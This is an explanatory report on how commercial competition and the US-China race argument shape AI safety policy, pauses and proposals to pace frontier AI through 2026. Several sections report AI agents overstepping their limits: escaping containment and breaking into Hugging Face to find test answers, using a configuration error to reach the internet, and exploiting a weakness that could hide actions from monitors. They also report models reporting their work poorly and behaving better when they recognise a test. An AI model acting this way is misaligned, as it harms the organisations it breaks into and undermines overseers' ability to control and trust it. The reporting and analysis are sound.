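The race argument supports more government intervention on chips. A country that wants to stay ahead has a reason to deny its rival the best hardware, and a short timeline makes that reason stronger. Export controls might last long enough to matter if AGI is two years away, whereas twenty years would give China time to build its own advanced chips. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called America's advantage in computing power essential because powerful AI would arrive in the coming years.

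The companies disagreed about the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Google said the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but remove the caps for countries that committed to "democratic AI". Anthropic wanted parts of the rule tightened. It thought smugglers could exploit an exemption that let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May.

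The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Huang argued that bans would drive Chinese customers to Huawei and help China build its own chip industry. Anthropic replied that China would pursue self-reliance anyway. It said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, which matters a great deal for running the newest reasoning models.

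Nvidia and Anthropic both said they wanted America to lead, and both had money at stake. Nvidia expected the April restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Anthropic does not sell chips, and it competes with the Chinese developers who would have bought them. By autumn 2026 Chinese companies could buy the more powerful H200 chip under licence, so Nvidia had largely won the argument over sales to China.

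### Short timelines as a reason for more rules

Congress can take several years to pass a law. In June 2026 Amodei argued that if powerful AI is only a year or two away, lawmakers who wait for it to arrive will act too late. He thought Anthropic's Mythos model had already proved that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which need approval before they carry passengers. Outside testers would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. OpenAI had also told the White House that AGI was near, but had used that claim to argue for relief from state laws.

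Trump had recently signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. It did so using export controls, a legal power associated with the race against China. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

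In September, Bessent said America could not pause because China would not, which shows the limit of this change. Later that month, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, and missing a deadline would not break the law.

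The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that some existing systems already have these traits. Congress has not passed the bill, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The race argument is strongest against bans like these, because American law would not stop a Chinese developer from continuing.

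### What companies say and what they lobby for

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation long before AGI became a common topic in Washington. Abiri recounts that Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Altman's position has changed more visibly. In May 2023 he told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and the same month he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the bloc's planned AI law. Two years later he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Bores, the New York legislator, criticised OpenAI for fighting audit proposals in Massachusetts and other states. According to Axios, he says technology companies have long paid lobbyists to do the opposite of what the companies say in public.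 OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

Anthropic's lobbying has been closer to its public warnings. Amodei says the company helped pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It was more hesitant about California's stricter SB 1047, which it supported only cautiously after legislators weakened the bill at its request. Anthropic's support for such rules is also partly in its own interest, because a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can.

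Federal lobbying disclosures are of limited help in checking these claims, because lobbyists must list the bills they worked on but not which side they took. Political donations can reveal more. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws and warns that such laws could help China gain the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

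### What the public thinks

Most Americans do not seem to accept the trade that Abiri describes. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. People may answer differently after hearing a politician warn about China, which the poll did not test.

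For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some Americans a nationalist message about AI and others a warning about the dangers of an arms race, then asked about policy towards China. People who had read the warning agreed more strongly with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. Those who had read the nationalist message or no message supported the two about equally. The experiment concerned military spending, not safety rules, and took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

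## Has competition changed how companies handle safety?

Competition has changed what the leading companies promise about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all written safety rules that take less careful rivals into account, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause. It is harder to establish whether competition has also shortened testing, because the best evidence comes from anonymous insiders and predates 2026. Despite the competition, OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice in 2026, the first time just as Anthropic was saying it had no need to pause.

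### Allowances for careless rivals

Frontier companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. High covers models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing them. Critical covers models that could create a new kind of threat, which also require safeguards during development.

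The current version, from April 2025, says that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on the least careful rival.

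The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one unguarded model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing them. But a rival's poor containment does not make anyone else's escaped AI less harmful. Suppose one company has a 5% chance each year of a disastrous escape and a more careful company has a 1% chance. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards and its chance rises to 4%, the yearly chance of at least one disaster rises from about 6% to about 9%. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers the company tracks, including AI that improves itself, so it relies on the first condition to rule out such a relaxation.

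Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly follows this distinction. When Google decides whether its protections against misuse are good enough, it may consider whether similarly capable public models have few protections, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. The framework does not list rivals' protections among the considerations for releasing models that could automate AI research. For the security of the model itself, though, Google may accept protection that matches what others give similar models, while OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to do better than the rival. Google also writes that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

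In the same edition, Google raised its recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the change was meant to protect against insiders and attackers who don't work for a government. So a company can allow for careless rivals and tighten its own rules at the same time.

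### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities were too advanced for its safety controls. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

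The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July gives the reason in more detail. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

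Anthropic still promises to delay, in some circumstances, AI that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, delaying as needed |
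| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

People who make the race argument usually describe the last situation, so Anthropic's promise to be careful is weakest when competition is most dangerous.

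This is the clearest case of competition changing a company's safety policy, because Anthropic named competition as the cause and made its remaining promises depend on it. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition it expected. It may have had other motives too. It had come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and citing rivals is an easier way to drop a promise to pause than admitting the promise might be hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

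In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to admit when a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Outsiders can now see more of Anthropic's reasoning than before, but the company no longer has a rule that requires it to stop.

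### Shorter tests and late documents

The best-known reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers, who had six months with GPT-4, now had only days with newer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published its clause about rivals shortly after these reports.

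Both newspapers relied on anonymous people who knew how OpenAI tested its models. The *Financial Times*' sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors, so their account is better evidence that competition was the cause than the shorter testing time alone. Some of the reduction in testing time may have been harmless, since OpenAI had automated many of its tests. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

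Safety documents were also late. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card, the document describing a model's risks and tests, in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its equivalent about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its document in August. One would expect delays like these from companies competing to release products. But Google called its early release experimental, and a company may finish its tests on time and still publish the document late.

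Companies may also hurry because they overestimate how close their rivals are. Greenblatt heard from a source he considers credible that OpenAI staff greatly overestimated other companies' progress on reasoning models when the company released o1 in 2024. If so, OpenAI revealed a valuable idea to its competitors because it wrongly believed they already had it.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. OpenAI first said on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and began releasing it on 3 September. It published an account of the danger before the launch, whereas some safety documents in earlier years were late. Greenblatt was alarmed that Astra could apparently solve hard mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring depends partly on reading that reasoning, and Greenblatt noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had found Astra much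 harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI has said nothing to show that competition led it to accept this drawback, though a company under less pressure might have waited for a better way to monitor the model.

Some looser safety requirements have explanations other than competition. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum gap between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to repeat tests instead of improving them. Testers at a company with no rivals could reasonably want the same change.

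A more suspicious change came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of its next level of protections about a week before announcing that the level was in place. The company no longer had to stop employees with access to certain systems from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that so few people had this access that the overall risk barely changed. Greenblatt objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. A launch deadline could plausibly explain the timing, and competition makes deadlines harder to move, but neither Greenblatt nor Anthropic has produced direct evidence that competition was the cause.

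### The pace of releases and the money for safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that new models lead customers to use its products more, which increases its revenue. It calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower development, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. OpenAI also released a model on 22 September.

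Anthropic itself says that competition is at least part of the cause here. A fast pace leaves less time to learn from one model before the next arrives, and a company whose revenue depends on the schedule loses money with every delay. This does not prove that testing is careless, since a company can hire more testers or release smaller improvements.

Figures on safety spending are rare. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

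One week of data cannot show whether competition has reduced the safety share, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with and no company without competitors to serve as a benchmark. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a hint, saying the company would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace. It does not say by how much, or whether the safety share would rise. Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety has to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, but gives no total for safety spending.

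Some safety work has gone faster than planned. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find ways around its protections against biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Such a system also protects a product that Anthropic wants to sell.

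### The July incident and OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. Other companies then searched their records, and Anthropic, Google and Meta found cases of their own agents exceeding their limits. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

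OpenAI has explained which protections were missing but has not blamed haste. It mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test and training run in which models used tools. A company under less pressure might have covered the rest. But OpenAI may have misjudged what its models could do. Similar cases at other companies fit either explanation, because those companies face the same competition and use much the same methods.

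OpenAI's next steps are easier to interpret. It stopped much of its research that let models run code. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as the reasons, and says the work had brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August.

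OpenAI's pause shows that competition does not always override caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. OpenAI slowed down without a promise from its closest rival to do the same. But the pause was short and partly unavoidable, since OpenAI had just learned that it could not reliably contain the models it was training.

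The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. Before restarting on 1 October, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found several new ways to escape, which OpenAI closed. Again, an accident caused the pause, and competition may have affected only how long it lasted.

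The new controls slow development more than the pauses because they are permanent. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. If its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of that work. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

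These controls have gaps. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that earlier in the year they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. OpenAI's rules have also lagged behind its models. It had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August, when it found that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described a full safety case (a rigorous argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) as an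 aspiration.

### Models held back

Three companies also delayed or restricted releases in 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* says that Google would give the US government access first, and that Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations.

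A company that withholds a model gives up sales, so these decisions are evidence that companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of competition. They are weaker evidence that the race slowed down, because a company can keep using a restricted model to write code and do research, which may help it build the next one sooner. It can also sell something else in the meantime, as OpenAI did on 22 September. Google announced its decision the day after it signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments, so political pressure may have mattered as much as caution.

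### How competition can reward safety

Customers also have reasons to want a well-behaved model. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts does not want the agent to exceed its instructions, so the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market was also a product defect. OpenAI evidently thought customers would care about good behaviour, because it promoted the earlier Astra as its "most aligned model to date". In a test that included tempting targets outside the assigned task, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pursued them 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

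Customers care less about safety measures that get in their way. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, which gives users a reason to try a less cautious company's product. Customers also can't see what happens inside a lab. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened in an internal test. Testers have to switch off some safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, but the stronger protections were still on the products customers used, as one would expect if commercial pressure helps decide where safety effort goes.

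Competition for scarce researchers gives companies a reason to be careful even in work that customers cannot see. Several senior people working on safety or ethics had left OpenAI by August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. This is one outsider's opinion, but it fits what employees at several companies were demanding that summer. A company may lose more from researchers resigning than from two weeks without training.

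Legal liability should work in a similar way, since any organisation that an agent breaks into could sue. OpenAI has apologised for breaches of Australian government websites and promised a task force with local experts. But there is little evidence that fear of lawsuits changed its behaviour. A new model brings in revenue immediately, while claims can take years to reach a judgment.

Companies also copy each other's safety practices. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's first scaling policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law, and in 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The copying supports Karnofsky's argument that a careful company can influence its rivals by example, at least when the example is easy to follow.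 Anthropic's promise to pause was much harder to follow, and Anthropic itself gave it up.

Investors seem to reward the appearance of caution more than a slower pace. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be calling for care to win over investors before going public. But AI shares fell after Amodei's September essay. They recovered after he and Altman stressed that their companies would not cut investment, and as traders returned out of enthusiasm for Meta's new AI assistant.

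## What happened when company leaders asked for a slower pace in 2026?

Between June and September 2026, leaders who had said their companies could not slow down alone asked for a joint slowdown. Their request tested the race argument, because a company that races only because its rivals won't stop should welcome a chance for all to stop at once. The heads of three rival companies quickly agreed in principle. By early December, however, the companies had announced no shared limit on speed, President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media had called the idea an attempt to hold China back. The main practical result was that Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

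### From a conditional offer to a public appeal

On 4 June Anthropic called it "good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI work. If there were a way to check that its closest competitors had stopped, it said, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" with them. Anthropic thought a company pausing alone would only change who was in front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the conditions for such a pause. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

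The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The petition had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

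Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. He also noticed that no one from xAI was on the list of prominent signatories.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported, so it was not a staff revolt. Supporting it committed the companies to little, since it asked the government to act and gave no date for slowing down. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, complained that phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought the petition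 needed mild wording to attract so many important signatures.

In September the requests became more direct. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter dated 4 September whose signatories wanted frontier companies to start negotiating a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with outside verification, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Two days later, Pachocki (2026) published an essay in *An Alien Mind* reporting that OpenAI was becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning. He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace" until developers share minimum safety standards.

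In the same essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he did not necessarily think a great acceleration was the right choice for researchers collectively.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became that dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.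 He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

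### Amodei's three steps

| Step | Who would act | Whom it bound in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company would give an outside team continuing access like that of its employees | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress | Nobody |
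| Global coordination | Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody |

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, examine how it trains its models and the finished products, and report incidents. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei promised them desks, access badges and company laptops. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

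The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a company will hesitate to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Their presence does not slow anyone down, however, because they can only report whether a company has kept its promises, and in September the companies had not promised one another anything about speed.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause would be an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

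Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract to stop together, and lower if each signs separately with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

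Courts may not accept safety as a defence under antitrust law. An engineers' association once told the Supreme Court that its members should not compete on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Judges might treat the risk of a global catastrophe differently, but a company that lost might have to pay three times the damage it caused. State prosecutors could also sue, even if the federal government approved of the pause.

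The companies knew about this problem before 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. The federal antitrust agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

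But antitrust law does not prevent all cooperation. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* quotes the Justice Department's antitrust chief as saying only that this was something "we monitor". Sharing information about copying carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit output, but the example shows that these rivals can work together despite some legal uncertainty when they share a commercial interest.

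Compliance is easier to verify inside companies that accept evaluators than between hostile countries. Amodei does not expect a full global pause, because verifying it would be extremely difficult. He would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might come later.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

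Amodei does not want American companies to slow down if that would let Chinese companies overtake them. So the extra year or two he hopes for would require an American lead at least that long, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Epoch AI's estimate of the lead is too short for that, and Trump's would allow only the lower end of Amodei's range.

Amodei also wants to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling, and protection against model theft and distillation. He argues that widening it over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. But he fears a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months and thinks powerful AI is likely within a year or two, so the negotiations might come too late. The controls also give Beijing a reason to see pacing as part of a plan to keep China behind.

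### How Washington and Beijing replied

Trump rejected the call for a slower pace, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before Amodei's essay.

The administration was more open to having companies inspected than to a slower pace. In the White House Accord at the end of September, companies promised outside audits, which resemble Amodei's first step.

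Alberto writes that Xi dismissed the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The accusation was partly fair, since Amodei openly wanted to restrict China's access to chips. But nobody had offered to slow down on equal terms, so the accusation doesn't show how Beijing would respond to such an offer.

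### What had changed by December

Companies kept releasing new models, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released one only ten days after Amodei's essay. These releases did not break any promise, because Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. That qualification also makes it hard to check whether companies are following his appeal. Until they agree on how to measure pace, a company that releases a model every few weeks can still say it would otherwise have gone faster.

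The promise about evaluators is easier to check. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the talks. OpenAI named its own evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

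| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people. No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
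| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors | Six people for four months, with limited access. Apollo may explain those limits publicly |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

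Anthropic came close to keeping its promise, at least with METR. OpenAI's arrangements are useful but narrower than Altman promised, since evaluators see only what a particular project needs, mostly for a limited time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but thinks the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. It was also under legal pressure, because California sued it the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its agents.

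These evaluators have less power than the bank supervisors Amodei mentioned. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that banks let supervisors in because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators on ordinary salaries will apply for jobs at the companies they inspect, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. METR's right to dispute redactions in public offers some protection against this, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators.

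In late November, Amodei (2026) proposed going beyond voluntary promises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposed protecting companies from lawsuits just because they had complied with the law. Such a law could remove much of the antitrust problem. In early December, he announced steps to slow development of Anthropic's next model.

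Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Fear of China could not justify a refusal in that case, though his other two reasons would still apply, so a clear answer would show how much of his position depends on the race.

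### Four explanations

The leaders may have been sincerely alarmed, advertising before a share sale, trying to shut out rivals, or making an offer they expected others to refuse. More than one of these can be true, but each would lead to different behaviour.

| Explanation | What leaders should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Accept real costs, even without partners, and keep asking after the share sale |
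| Marketing before a share sale | Choose warnings that cost little, make them before the sale and lose interest afterwards |
| Shutting out rivals | Propose rules that burden competitors more than themselves |
| A safe offer | Set conditions that others are unlikely to meet, do little to help them, and retreat if they accept |

The timing supports the marketing explanation. Anthropic made its June offer three days after filing confidentially for its IPO, and Amodei published his September essay about two months before the shares went on sale. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is real but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The petition does little to settle the question, because employees who own shares also benefit from a successful sale.

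Marketing may help to explain when Anthropic spoke, but it fits later events less well. It does not explain why Amodei published his proposal for a law with stricter rules after the share sale, when he could have dropped the subject. Altman backed pacing at about the time he said OpenAI would not go public that year, and Musk's SpaceX was already listed when he replied.

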